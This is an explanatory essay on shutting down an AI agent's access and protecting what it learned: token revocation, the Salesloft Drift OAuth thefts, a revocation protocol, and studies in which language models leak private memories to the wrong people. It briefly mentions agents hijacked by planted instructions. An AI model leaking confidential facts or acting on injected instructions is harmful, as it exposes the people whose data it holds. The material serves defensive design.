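The agent can return the company's spreadsheet by sending the file, but sending back an access token doesn't end the agent's access. A token is a string of characters, so the agent still has it after sending it. Equally usable copies may also remain in a backup, in a temporary folder or with anyone who saw the token on the way.

When an agent hands back a credential, nobody can prove that no copy exists, so somebody always has to get the issuer, the system that created the token or key, to stop accepting it. After that, leftover copies are mostly harmless. By contrast, a client whose lawyer returns an office key usually changes the lock only if they suspect there is a duplicate.

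### Tokens and keys

The invoice agent's access token probably works for only a limited time. Many online services issue such tokens under OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a company give a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. When the access token expires, the program can use a second credential, the refresh token, to get a new one. A stolen access token may work for an hour, but a thief who has the refresh token may be able to keep getting new access tokens until somebody notices.

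The agent copied a key into the script "match_orders". Keys of this kind often have no expiry date, and several programs may share one. Deleting the line from the script removes only that copy, so the company still has to rotate the key by getting a new one from the service that issued it and having the service disable the old one. Every program that uses the old key then stops working until somebody gives it the new one, so people tend to put off the job.

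*Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, gives the right order for retiring a related kind of credential, the keys an issuer uses to sign tokens. Systems should first stop recognising a retired key, and then its owner must destroy every copy, including backups and archives. The draft also recommends keeping an inventory of what each key is for, where it is used and how long it should last. With this inventory, the company would know what will break when it rotates the agent's key.

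### What revocation reaches

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard way to cancel an OAuth token. It is meant to prevent abuse of abandoned tokens, such as those that remain valid after someone uninstalls an app. The program sends the token and proof of its identity to a designated address on the issuer's server. The server checks that it issued the token to this program, invalidates it, and replies with code 200, for success.

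Which tokens the server cancels depends on which one the program sends. If the program sends the refresh token, the server should also cancel the access tokens that came from the same approval, provided it can revoke access tokens. If the program sends only the access token, the server may cancel the refresh token too but doesn't have to. An agent that gives up only its access token may therefore leave behind a working refresh token, which can be used to get a new access token.

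Some access tokens keep working after a successful revocation. Some services check with the issuer every time a program presents a token, so they detect a revocation quickly. Others accept self-contained tokens, which include the details of the permission, so these services don't need to check with the issuer. The issuer could notify them of a revocation, but RFC 7009 doesn't define a way to do it. Without a notification, the token works until it expires, which is one reason NIST recommends that access tokens last no more than an hour.

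A 200 response also doesn't prove that the agent's token was revoked, because the server sends the same code for an invalid token, which needs no revoking. If the agent accidentally cuts off the token's last character, it will get a 200 while the real token stays live. A 503 is clearer, since the agent then has to assume the token still exists. It may try again later, although an agent on its last turn may not get the chance.

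RFC 7009 doesn't cover the copied key, which isn't an OAuth token. A successor with its own identity can't use the RFC's method to revoke its predecessor's token, though the company or the issuer can cancel the token by other means. Lodderstedt and colleagues say they did not design revocation as a defence against theft, but it can still limit the damage, as a large theft in 2025 showed.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

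Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to find potential customers. Drift held tokens for its users' accounts at other services, including Salesforce, where many businesses keep client information. Intruders got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to the law firm McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*.

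Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported for Google, in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that the thieves used the still-valid tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August. They then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. They deleted the jobs that had run their queries, but the logs remained.

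Salesloft says it has more than 5,000 customers, and CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* reports that up to 700 were affected. The thieves also took tokens for hundreds of other services that connect to Salesloft, including Slack and OpenAI, according to Krebs on Security (2025). They needed no flaw in Salesforce, because the tokens were genuine. Attacks like this often go unnoticed because the intruder does only what the token's rightful user could do.

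On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift but, as Krebs on Security points out, did not indicate that the tokens had been stolen. A customer who merely reconnected would have had no reason to check the stolen data for passwords. By 28 August, Google was advising customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised, whichever service it was for.

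One victim was the security company SpyCloud, whose *Salesloft Drift Incident* describes it as a former customer that revoked the token when it learned of the possible break-in. SpyCloud doesn't say when it stopped being a customer, but the token appears to have outlasted the contract. If somebody had revoked the token when the contract ended, the stolen copy would probably have been useless by August.

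In this case, people stole credentials that an AI product was holding for its users. No AI agent decided to do anything wrong. But an agent that works across several systems holds the same kind of tokens, and it may stop without anyone thinking about them.

### Late effects

Cancelling an agent does not always stop actions already under way. Even a perfect revocation wouldn't recall the invoice agent's payment batch. If the payment system accepted the batch at 16:05, it may never check the token again.

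Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, ask how to know when an agent's authority can no longer have any effect. In their counterexample, an agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The person in charge then cancels the task and gets a successful reply, revokes the agent's token, and sees its process exit. But a worker program on another computer still picks up the queued message and turns the reservation into a real transaction.

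Each of the three checks was accurate, but none covered the queue:

| Check | What it establishes | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The cancellation got a successful reply | The other system accepted or attempted the cancellation | Work that had already started can finish |
| The issuer revoked the token | The issuer no longer accepts this token | Other tokens derived from it, and jobs already accepted, can carry on |
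| The process exited | This one program has ended | Queues, timers and remote tasks can keep running |

Shutting down the worker would stop the transaction but might also stop somebody else's work. In the example, the worker has a second, independent authority, perhaps another department that uses it for its own jobs. So a good shutdown has to end everything that depends on the agent's authority and leave the rest running.

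#### The protocol

Zhu and Wang propose a protocol for this. Put in terms of the invoice agent, it has six steps.

1. **Retire the authority.** A central ledger gives the agent's authority a version number. To retire it, the ledger moves to the next number, after which nobody can issue or extend permissions under the old one. The ledger also freezes a list of the systems that the agent's work could reach and the messages already sent.
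2. **Find what depends on it.** For each task, token and queued message, the software looks up which authority it is actually using. A worker that could run on either of two authorities can switch to the other, but only for the same remaining work and with a record of the switch. A worker that needs both has to stop.
3. **Fence each system.** The payment system, the scheduler and any other system that can act start refusing requests under the old number. A request may slip in after step 1 and before the fence goes up. The system then issues a receipt showing that it accepted the request before the fence.
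4. **Account for messages in transit.** The software matches every message sent under the old authority with what became of it.
5. **Collect signed reports.** Each system reports what it has closed, what is still open and what it can't determine.
6. **Combine the reports.** A verifier checks that they cover the whole list and refer to the same shutdown, and then gives a verdict.

Step 4 prevents a mistake that is easy to make with two honest systems. The first reports that it has nothing left to send, the second that it has received nothing, and a message is travelling between them. Let *T* be the set of messages sent under the old authority before step 1, *S* the set that the senders report, and *R* the set for which the receivers can show an outcome, whether they accepted the message, refused it or let it expire. The protocol requires

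*S* = *T* = *R*.

It compares individual messages instead of totals, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out in a count.

The fences in step 3 also mean that the payment system doesn't have to compare its clock with the ledger's. It only has to check whether a request came before or after the fence in its own log.

The verdict can be quiescent, not quiescent or indeterminate. Quiescent means that the retired authority can't cause any new action in the listed systems. The verdict is "not quiescent" if the verifier has found something still live, even if other reports are missing. If it has found nothing live but can't rule it out, perhaps because a system hasn't responded, the verdict is indeterminate. Waiting doesn't change an indeterminate verdict to quiescent, or a payment marked "unknown" in the handover record to "done".

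#### Tests and limits

Zhu and Wang built a working version and ran it through 17 scenarios. Some of these compared different ways of stopping a worker that had already scheduled an action:

| What happened after the worker scheduled the action | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | The late action went through both times |
| Cancellation, and the ledger retired the authority | 1 | The late action went through |
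| The same, with a fence | 2 | The system refused the late action both times |
| The same, with a restart or an out-of-date program | 2 | The system refused the late action both times |

The run in the second row is the most useful warning. Retiring the authority centrally is roughly what people mean by "we've revoked its access", but the action still went through because the system carrying it out had no fence to block it.

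All 17 scenarios had the expected outcome. The verifier returned quiescent in six, not quiescent in three and indeterminate in two. A separately written checking program agreed with all 17 results. The researchers also altered records of the runs and recomputed the hashes to hide the changes, and the checker rejected all 44 altered records.

These tests checked the protocol's logic using entries in a local file as the actions, with no real bank, cloud service or scheduler. The scenarios were chosen by hand, so they can't be used to estimate how often late effects occur in practice.

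The accompanying proof makes the demanding assumptions that someone has registered every system the agent's work could reach, and that each system reliably refuses requests after its fence. The verdict doesn't cover unregistered systems. If a system can't be queried or fenced and has no reliable expiry to wait for, the verdict is indeterminate, possibly forever. A quiescent verdict also doesn't mean that earlier actions were undone, so if the batch went out before the fence, the suppliers have still been paid.

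A small company is unlikely to have a ledger that controls its bank's software. It can still go through its systems one at a time, check what each has already accepted from the agent, and set it to accept nothing more from the agent.

### The order of exit

An agent needs access to clean up after it stops a task, but the longer it keeps that access, the longer the agent or someone who steals its credentials can misuse it. The access can also outlast the agent's right to use it. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement of Agency, an agent's actual authority ends when the agent has notice that the principal has revoked it, or when the principal has notice that the agent has given it up, but the agent's access token keeps working until someone revokes it.

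A sensible exit has four steps: report, transfer, revoke, and confirm. Before the first step, the agent should switch off anything that would still take effect after it leaves, such as the nightly job, where it is allowed to.

The agent sends its report before handing back its credentials because it may need its token to do so. A reply without a tool call ends the run, so an agent that still has steps to take has to send the report through a messaging tool. Otherwise, it can make the report its final reply and leave the rest to the agent software.

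The transfer gives the successor the files, the scheduled jobs and its own credential. It should come before revocation because files and jobs sometimes belong to the account that created them, and closing that account can lock everyone out of them. The successor should never inherit the old token. If two agents have used the same token, the log may not show which one made a payment, and the company can't revoke the token without cutting off both.

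Then somebody revokes the token, and somebody else confirms that it no longer works. The agent is badly placed to test its own token, and Lodderstedt and colleagues forbid a program to try a token again after a success reply to the revocation request. The company can instead check whether the agent is still on the issuer's list of programs with access, if the issuer keeps one. It should also check the systems where the agent worked, since the issuer has no record of the payment batch.

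In an emergency, the company has to revoke the agent's access first. If someone has stolen the token or taken control of the agent with planted instructions, an orderly handover would give them more time. The agent then can't tidy up, so the company has to rely on the handover record and the log. Salesloft and Salesforce were right to revoke Drift's tokens before every customer knew what had happened, though the notice should have said more.

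In ordinary cases, the operator can greatly reduce the conflict by removing access in stages. As soon as the invoice agent decides to stop, the agent software could revoke its permission to make payments but let it keep the scheduler, its folder and the messaging tool for ten more minutes. This only works if the agent has separate tokens for separate jobs, because with a single token the operator can only leave all access in place or remove all of it.

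### Who should revoke

| Method | After a crash | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent revokes its own token | Doesn't work | The agent may forget, or revoke the wrong token |
| The agent software asks the issuer to revoke it | Works if the software survives | It doesn't know about copies the agent made |
| The issuer revokes it on the company's request | Works | Somebody has to notice and ask |
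| The token expires | Works | It stays live until then, and may expire in the middle of the tidying up |

The agent knows things that nobody else does, such as whether it copied a key into a script, so it should list its credentials and their locations in the handover record. But the operator shouldn't rely on the agent to end its own access, because an agent that had gone wrong would be the most likely to fail to do so.

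The agent software is a better choice for routine use. The issuer usually gives the token to this software, so RFC 7009 allows it to revoke the token, and it can detect when the loop has ended. It can also keep the refresh token and give the tools only short-lived access tokens. When the run ends, it revokes the refresh token and stops requesting new tokens.

If the computer running the software fails as well, expiry is the only way to end access that needs nobody to act. Zhu and Wang mention credentials that expire unless a controlling program keeps renewing them. The drawback is that a brief network fault can also cut off an agent that was working properly, perhaps halfway through a payment. A one-hour lifetime is a reasonable compromise for a token that reads invoices, but rather long for one that can send money.

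NIST's draft guidance for US federal agencies and their cloud providers calls for both short token lifetimes and the revocation of tokens that are compromised, lost or no longer needed. The last category includes the tokens of an agent that has stopped for innocent reasons.

As a more basic precaution, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other national cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, because the alternatives may carry less risk. The nightly job is a good candidate for an ordinary script that someone in the company owns and that has permission to do only one thing, because there would then be nothing to clean up when an agent withdraws.

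### Telling outsiders

Revoking an agent's credentials cuts off its access to software, but a supplier who gets an email doesn't check whether the sender's token is still valid. Suppose the invoice agent has been writing to Harlow Ltd from the company's email address, asking for missing documents and agreeing on payment dates. Harlow will naturally assume that these arrangements still stand and it can keep dealing with the agent.

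Under US agency law, someone has apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes that they can act for the principal, and the belief comes from something the principal said or did. According to the American Law Institute, apparent authority can continue after actual authority ends, until it is no longer reasonable for the outsider to believe that the agent still has authority.

This can be expensive for a principal who tells nobody. *Sherman, Taff and Bangert, P.C., Respondent, v. Clark Equipment Company, Appellant* (Spinden, 2004), a Missouri appeals court case, involved David Field, a lawyer who managed forklift lawsuits for Clark Equipment. Field regularly assigned cases to Wayne Taff, a lawyer at an outside firm. In 1992 Clark Equipment moved the forklift business into a separate company, and Field went with it, but nobody told Taff. Field's letterhead changed, but Taff saw no significance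 in this because the office was in the same town and the work went on as before.

Field later assigned Taff three more cases in Clark Equipment's name. When the bill came, Clark Equipment argued that Field had no longer been its agent. The court held that this made no difference, because a principal has a duty to notify people who have dealt with its agent. Clark Equipment had to pay more than $96,000 in fees and interest.

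Much like Taff, a service that accepts self-contained tokens goes on honouring an old permission because the permission looks the same and the service has received no notice that it ended.

Legal writers disagree about whether outsiders always need direct notice. *Termination Of Agent's Authority*, an excerpt from an older treatise on Chest of Books, requires notice to everyone who has dealt with the agent and to others whom the earlier arrangement is likely to mislead. It makes an exception for an agent authorised to do only a single act. Watts (2018) argues that notice is the ideal but not the only way to end apparent authority, which should last only while relying on it is reasonable. On that view, an outsider who has learned some other way that the agent's authority has ended isn't entitled to direct notice.

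The company shouldn't stake money on this argument. Taff saw a clue and missed its meaning, and a supplier could easily miss the meaning of a changed email signature. The Restatement also defines an agent as a person, so it is uncertain how far a court would apply these rules to software. But a supplier has the same practical problem whether a person or a program wrote the emails, and one message solves it.

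The company should send the message, since its conduct led the supplier to trust the agent. It can say that the agent no longer handles invoices, name a person to contact, and ask the supplier to check any outstanding arrangement with that person. It needn't explain why the agent stopped, which is useful if the supplier may be the forger. The company can find the recipients in the log, which records whom the agent wrote to.

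### Closing the invoice agent's access

Someone other than the manager who may have forged the approvals should supervise the closure of the agent's access, because anyone holding the agent's live token could make payments that the payment system would record as the agent's.

The scheduler confirmed at 16:20 that the nightly job was off, so no new run will start. The company should still check whether an earlier run is going or has left messages in a queue, and whether the job has its own credential, which revoking the agent's token would not disable. The company should keep the job switched off and its settings in place until the investigation is over.

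After the agent sends its message and ends its run, the agent software revokes the refresh token, then the access token if the issuer allows it. A self-contained access token may keep working for up to an hour, or longer, so the company should ask the payment system to block the agent's account directly. Someone then checks both the issuer's list and the payment system.

Removing the copied key from the script won't be enough, because the original script is going into sealed storage as evidence with the key still in it. The company has to rotate the key:

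1. find every program that uses it
2. get a new key and give it to those programs
3. have the issuer disable the old key and confirm that it no longer works
4. check the service's records for any use of the old key that nobody can explain

If there are already signs of misuse, the third step should come first, even though some programs will stop working for a while.

None of these steps can recall payment batch B-17. Blocking the agent's account may stop new requests, but it won't necessarily affect a batch the payment system has already accepted. Once someone has checked the batch's status, the company can decide whether to cancel it if it is still pending, or ask for some of the money back if it has gone out. Until then, the company can record that the agent's token no longer works, but it shouldn't record that everything the agent started has stopped.

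## Keeping confidential what the agent learned

Revoking the invoice agent's token stops it from opening the salary list again, but the agent has already read the list. A human bookkeeper who left after reading it would still know the salaries, and the company could only ask them to keep quiet. An AI instance that has ended no longer knows the salaries, so what it learned remains only if somebody stored it, whether in a memory that later agents can read, in a saved conversation, or in a model that a developer trained on that conversation.

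The operator and the developer are therefore mostly the ones who must keep what the agent learned confidential. Lawyers can't erase what they know, so the rules for lawyers focus on what they may do with it.

### What a lawyer may not reveal or use

Rule 1.9(c) forbids lawyers from revealing a former client's information or using it to that client's disadvantage. Suppose a lawyer negotiated a supply contract for a company and learned that it would have paid 10% more. The lawyer would reveal this information by telling it to a supplier, and would use it by advising the supplier to hold out for 10% more without explaining why. The company might never discover the second breach, because the lawyer would not have told anyone the secret.

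The ban on revealing is the broader of the two. According to Bloomberg Law, it has no time limit and covers even facts in public records. In 2012, Ohio's highest court suspended a lawyer for a year for emailing a college football coach about a man who had only discussed hiring the lawyer. The lawyer argued that the information was generally known, which was true of a raid on the man's home but not of the details the man had given in their meeting.

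The "generally known" exception lets a lawyer use a client's information but never reveal it, according to the abstract of ABA Formal Opinion 479 (December 2017) quoted by the patent-law blog Patently-O (2017). The exception is also narrow under the opinion. According to ABA Journal's *Can news on social media be 'generally known'?*, information doesn't qualify just because people discussed it in open court or could find it in a library. The public or the client's industry must widely recognise it, though it may have spread through social media.

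Courts disagreed about whether court papers count as generally known. A federal court in Pennsylvania held in 1993 that they did, because anyone could ask the clerk for a copy. Twenty years later, a bankruptcy court in Virginia held that a divorce settlement in a courthouse file was not generally known, although a celebrity's settlement on the front page of the tabloids might be. The stricter view suits AI agents much better. An agent can search millions of public documents in minutes, so an exception for anything somebody could find would leave very little protected.

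Lawyers may reuse general know-how from past work. Under the Restatement of the Law Governing Lawyers, a lawyer who learns how best to frame an argument before a particular judge can use that knowledge later, even against the former client in an unrelated case. An article from the Minnesota State Bar Association (2018) criticises Opinion 479 for not addressing this "stock-in-trade" exception.

Know-how can be hard to separate from a client's habits, which lawyers call "playbook" information. Patently-O notes that jurisdictions differ on whether playbook information is confidential. The invoice agent learned that banks round foreign payments, which is know-how. It also treated differences of less than $2 as matches. A supplier who knew this could add $1.90 to every invoice, so the company has good reason to keep it secret.

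The general law of agency is stricter in that an agent can breach it without harming the principal. Section 8.05 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency forbids agents to use or communicate a principal's confidential information for their own purposes or a third party's. A bookkeeping service that used one customer's prices to advise another would breach this rule even if the first customer lost nothing.

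An older version of that Restatement let former agents use the customer names they remembered, but not written lists. This made sense for people, who forget most names and can't hand their memory to a colleague. An AI agent's persistent memory is a written list, so the exception shouldn't cover it.

### Three ways the information survives

| Route | What survives | Who can reach it | What deletion achieves |
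|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent memory | Facts and summaries from earlier tasks | Later instances that use the same memory, and whoever manages it | It removes the entry, but not other copies or the original conversation |
| Stored conversations | The text, including what the agent read from files | The operator, the developer within its terms, and sometimes a court | It removes the text after a delay, with exceptions |
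| Training | Changes to the numbers that make up the model | Potentially anyone who uses the model | It keeps the text out of future training, but existing models don't change |

#### Persistent memory

An agent's memory can be as simple as a text file that the agent software loads at the start of each task. Some systems fill their memory automatically. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, a background process called "dreaming" picks out useful information from a ChatGPT user's past conversations. OpenAI found that factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026. Users generally want better recall, but it also increases the amount of information a system could reveal.

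The software copies information out of conversations, and OpenAI warns that a saved memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from. To remove a fact completely, a user has to clear it from saved memories, the memory summary, chats, uploaded files and connected apps. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

Not creating the memory is easier. ChatGPT's temporary chats don't add to memory, and OpenAI doesn't train on them, according to OpenAI's *Temporary Chat FAQ*. These chats can still use existing memories if the user chooses the personalised setting, and OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days. An operator can similarly give the invoice agent read-only memory.

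#### Stored conversations

The stored conversation is usually the most complete record because everything the agent read passed through the model as text, so if the agent opened the salary list, the developer received the salaries.

For consumer accounts, Anthropic promises to delete a conversation from its storage within 30 days of the user deleting it, according to *How long do you store my data?* If automated safety systems flag the conversation as breaking the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. OpenAI's usual 30-day deletion doesn't cover chats it has already de-identified, according to *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Court orders can override such promises, as the preservation order against OpenAI did.

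Businesses with "zero data retention" agreements avoid this storage, but the terms can change quickly. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required 30 days of storage for its most capable models on every platform, for safety reasons. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the company reversed this less than three months after launching the models. OpenAI had meanwhile announced a way to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' prompts. An operator therefore needs to check the terms for the model it uses, and again when it changes models.

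#### Training

Since 2025, Anthropic has asked consumers whether it may train on their chats and coding sessions. It extended the storage period to five years for users who agree (Anthropic, 2025) and keeps this data in de-identified form. A user can later stop future training by switching off the setting, but their data stays in training runs already under way and in models already trained.

According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the company may train on what ordinary users type, and on ChatGPT's memories of them, unless they opt out. It does not train on data from Team and Enterprise customers.

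The type of account affects whether a company's data can be used for training. Anthropic's consumer terms also cover its coding agent when someone runs it from a personal subscription. If a bookkeeper at the service used their own account for the company's invoices, with the training setting on, the salary list could end up in training data without the company's agreement.

De-identifying the text helps, but it mostly removes names and similar details. Even without names, a list of 12 salaries at a small forklift dealer in a named town may identify its staff fairly well.

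### What models reveal from memory

An operator could store everything and trust the model to judge what to mention. Experiments since late 2025 suggest that this is risky.

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, invented ten people with about 147 facts each, on matters such as health, money and legal trouble. They gave models all the facts about a person and asked them to write messages on the person's behalf, for example to a landlord or a bank. For each of about 46 such tasks per person, GPT-5 labelled facts as necessary or inappropriate to share, from the viewpoints of people with three different attitudes to privacy. The researchers scored only the facts that got the same label from all three viewpoints.

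Each model ran every task five times, and a fact counted as leaked if the model revealed it at least once where it shouldn't have. The leak rate was 14.8% for GPT-4o, 25.1% for GPT-5, 44.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B. GPT-4o leaked least but also included only 44% of the necessary facts, compared with 57% for GPT-5.

The models often identified the right subject but shared too much about it. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office most of the financial facts it needed and some it didn't. Other errors were stranger, such as telling an emergency room about a withheld $3,500 bonus. Instructions to protect privacy reduced the leaks mainly by making the model share less of everything.

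Small risks add up over many tasks. If a model has a probability *p* of revealing a fact each time, and the occasions are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An agent that handles a company's invoices every week for a year has many chances to reveal a salary. If each task carries a 1% risk of a leak, the chance of at least one leak reaches 33% after 40 tasks. In the experiment, GPT-5's leak rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran each task five times.

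These models are old, and the people and messages were artificial. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) also reports that much of the released data lacks labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce. But later work has found similar problems in agents. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), agents with memory broke rules more often than those without it, and the gap grew with use.

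Training can reduce the leaks. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model revealed about 26% of the protected facts after 48 CIMemories tasks, but less than 5% after the researchers trained it to judge what each situation called for. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that harmless-looking fine-tuning, such as training a model to be more helpful, can weaken its judgement about what to keep private, so an operator who customises a model should retest it.

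Another option is to show the model fewer memories. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether memories intruded on unrelated conversations, using examples chosen to be difficult. The median failure rate for 18 models was 53%, and individual models' rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. When the software supplied only memories very similar to the question, the average failure rate for a group of models fell from 50% to zero. But the models then failed 97% of the time on questions that needed a memory, up from 20%.

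#### Secrets that no single memory contains

An operator might filter out sensitive memories before storing them. This works for a fact like a salary, but not for a secret that emerges only when an agent combines several individually harmless facts.

*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents 288 cases of this kind. In one, a user mentions a payment date in one session and a programme name in another, and a directory shows that the programme is for people behind on their rent. The agent then has to write a message about the changed payment date, and the message doesn't need to mention the arrears. Across six memory systems with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, agents revealed the complete secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, counting only those where they did so in at least two of three attempts.

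They then tried several remedies. These are the results for one of the memory systems, A-Mem:

| Change | Cases with the secret revealed | Cases with the task completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 20.1% |
| Tell the model to share as little as possible | 13.2% | 20.2% |
| Mask personal details in the memories | 0% | 5.2% |
| Remove names and labels that link the memories | 5.6% | 19.2% |
| Supply only one memory | 0% | 13.2% |
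| Have a second model edit or block the answer | 0% | 27.8% |

The second model appears to be the best remedy, though the researchers gave it an advantage by telling it what each task permitted. Its higher completion rate came mostly from tasks that counted as complete only if the answer left out unrelated personal details. Telling the model to be discreet worked better with another memory system, MemGPT, where it roughly halved the leak rate. The researchers tested only fairly small models, so the rates may be quite different for the strongest ones.

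The suspected forgery could leak in the same way. One memory might record that a certain manager approves invoices from Harlow, another that invoice 340 came from Harlow, and a third that an agent stopped at invoice 340 because of the signatures. No single memory contains an accusation, but a later agent could combine all three and tell a colleague that the manager is under suspicion.

### Working for a competitor

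Suppose the bookkeeping service also works for one of the company's competitors, and both companies buy from Harlow Ltd. The competitor asks its agent whether Harlow is charging a fair price, and the most useful evidence is in the company's invoices.

Lawyers have detailed rules for this situation. A lawyer may ordinarily serve two competing businesses in unrelated matters. But Rule 1.9(a) bars a lawyer from acting against a former client in the same or a substantially related matter without that client's written consent. Rule 1.10 usually extends the restriction to everyone in the lawyer's firm, since colleagues talk and share files.

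When the lawyer brought the conflict from a previous firm, the Model Rules let the new firm use a screen instead. The firm keeps the lawyer off the case, gives them no share of its fee, tells the former client in writing, and certifies on request that the screen is working. Not every state accepts this, partly because the former client has to trust people they can't observe.

A new instance of an AI model has one advantage over a screened lawyer, because the lawyer has to keep a secret that the instance never received. If the company and its competitor have separate instances, storage and credentials, and nobody trains the model on either one's data, the competitor's agent has nothing to reveal. The two companies can then use the same model without a conflict of interest.

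#### Shared memory

Separate instances are not enough to protect confidentiality if they read from the same memory. Many memory systems retrieve whatever is most similar to the current question. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) warns that such systems are especially prone to leaks if similarity, rather than an explicit access rule, determines what an agent can see. The risk is particularly high between competitors because they ask about the same suppliers, products and prices. When the competitor asks about Harlow, the company's notes on Harlow will probably be among the closest matches.

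The service could let the agents decide what belongs in a shared memory. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) tested this with 265 scenarios in which colleagues used the same AI system but weren't all entitled to the same information. With GPT-5.6 Sol and one agent per person, 14.9% to 28.0% of the restricted facts reached the wrong person's agent, depending on the privacy instructions. When the agents were also given both private and shared memory, the range rose to 35.6% to 50.0%. They sent each other fewer inappropriate messages, but largely because they were reading the information from memory.

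Newer models didn't solve the problem. The researchers counted a run as a failure if the system leaked anything or missed a fact it needed. Even the best setup, GPT-6 Astra with one agent per person and no memory, failed in 79.6% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never shared personal facts unrelated to the task, but it often shared private facts that looked relevant. An agent like this probably wouldn't mention the salary list in a conversation about forklift parts, but it might well mention it when somebody asks how to cut costs.

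The scenarios involved colleagues, and a leak to a competitor would usually be worse. The service should therefore give each customer a separate memory and enforce the separation with ordinary software, not the model's judgment. It also has to separate the less visible places where text can persist. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of security research, describes how one user's data can remain in temporary working storage and reach the next user if the system doesn't clear it between sessions.

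Testing each task on its own won't reveal leaks from one task to another. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) points out that most tests reset the agent between tasks, which erases the information that might have leaked. The service can instead put an invented price in a test customer's records, run jobs for a second test customer, and check whether the price appears.

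#### Training on both customers

Confidential information is harder to contain once it has been used in training, because every instance runs on the same trained model and there is no separate store to close off. A price that appeared once in the training data may well leave no trace, but the company can't easily check.

The model might also use what it learned without revealing it. If a developer trained it on many of the company's negotiations, it might bargain better against the company without quoting any of them. Rule 1.9(c) forbids lawyers to do this, but nobody may be able to tell when a model has done it. The practical answer is to keep customers' confidential data out of training unless they have agreed to its use knowing that they can't take it back.

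The service can still improve from experience. It can tell all its agents to look for rounding in foreign payments, because that is general know-how, but it shouldn't reveal which customer accepts differences below $2. A person should review these lessons before they go into shared instructions, since an agent writing about its own work may easily include the customer's name or a detail that identifies them.

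Lawyers' screens also require notice, and giving notice would be a good habit for the service too. The company may not mind that the service works for a competitor, but it should be able to ask how the service keeps the two companies' records apart.

### When someone may disclose

The simplest exception to the duty of confidentiality is consent. The company can let the service share its prices with the competitor, though the manager who may have forged the approvals shouldn't be the one to give that consent.

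Another exception, in Rule 1.6(b), permits lawyers to reveal what is reasonably necessary to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. The rule also covers some crimes and frauds that would cause substantial financial injury, if the client has used the lawyer's services to commit them. Rule 1.9(c) extends these exceptions to former clients. They mostly permit disclosure but don't require it.

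An agent shouldn't use this exception to contact outsiders on its own initiative, for the same reasons that it shouldn't become a whistleblower when it stops. It should report the danger to its principal or the operator's named contact, and a person can then decide whether to report it further.

The invoice case mostly doesn't need the exception. If the company is the victim, telling it about the signatures doesn't breach its confidence. Telling Harlow or the police would be a disclosure, and the company can decide for itself whether to tell them.

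#### When a court asks

Courts can also compel disclosure. A lawyer's duty of confidentiality gives way to a valid court order, but attorney-client privilege may stop the court from demanding the information. The privilege protects confidential communications between client and lawyer made for the purpose of legal advice.

Attorney-client privilege lasts unusually long and can continue after the client dies. In July 1993 Vince Foster, a White House lawyer, consulted a private lawyer about possible investigations, and killed himself nine days later. A prosecutor wanted the private lawyer's notes for a criminal inquiry. In *Swidler & Berlin v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the notes were still privileged. It reasoned that people care about what happens to their reputations and families after they die, and might not speak frankly if their lawyers could later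 have to disclose what they said.

What someone tells an AI system may have much less protection. Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to prepare reports on a possible defence after he learned that prosecutors were investigating. The FBI later seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York held that prosecutors could read them (Rakoff, 2026).

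The judge gave several reasons. Privilege protects a client's relationship with a licensed professional who has duties to the client and can be disciplined for breaking them, and Claude is not a lawyer. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect the conversations, train on them and disclose them to third parties, so Heppner couldn't reasonably expect them to stay confidential. Heppner's lawyers hadn't asked for the reports, and sending them to the lawyers afterwards didn't make them privileged. The separate protection for materials that lawyers prepare for litigation didn't apply either, for a similar reason.

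A footnote may matter more to businesses. Heppner had typed in information from his lawyers, and the judge wrote that even if it was privileged, he gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. An agent that reads a company's folders could come across letters from the company's lawyers and send them to a developer in the same way.

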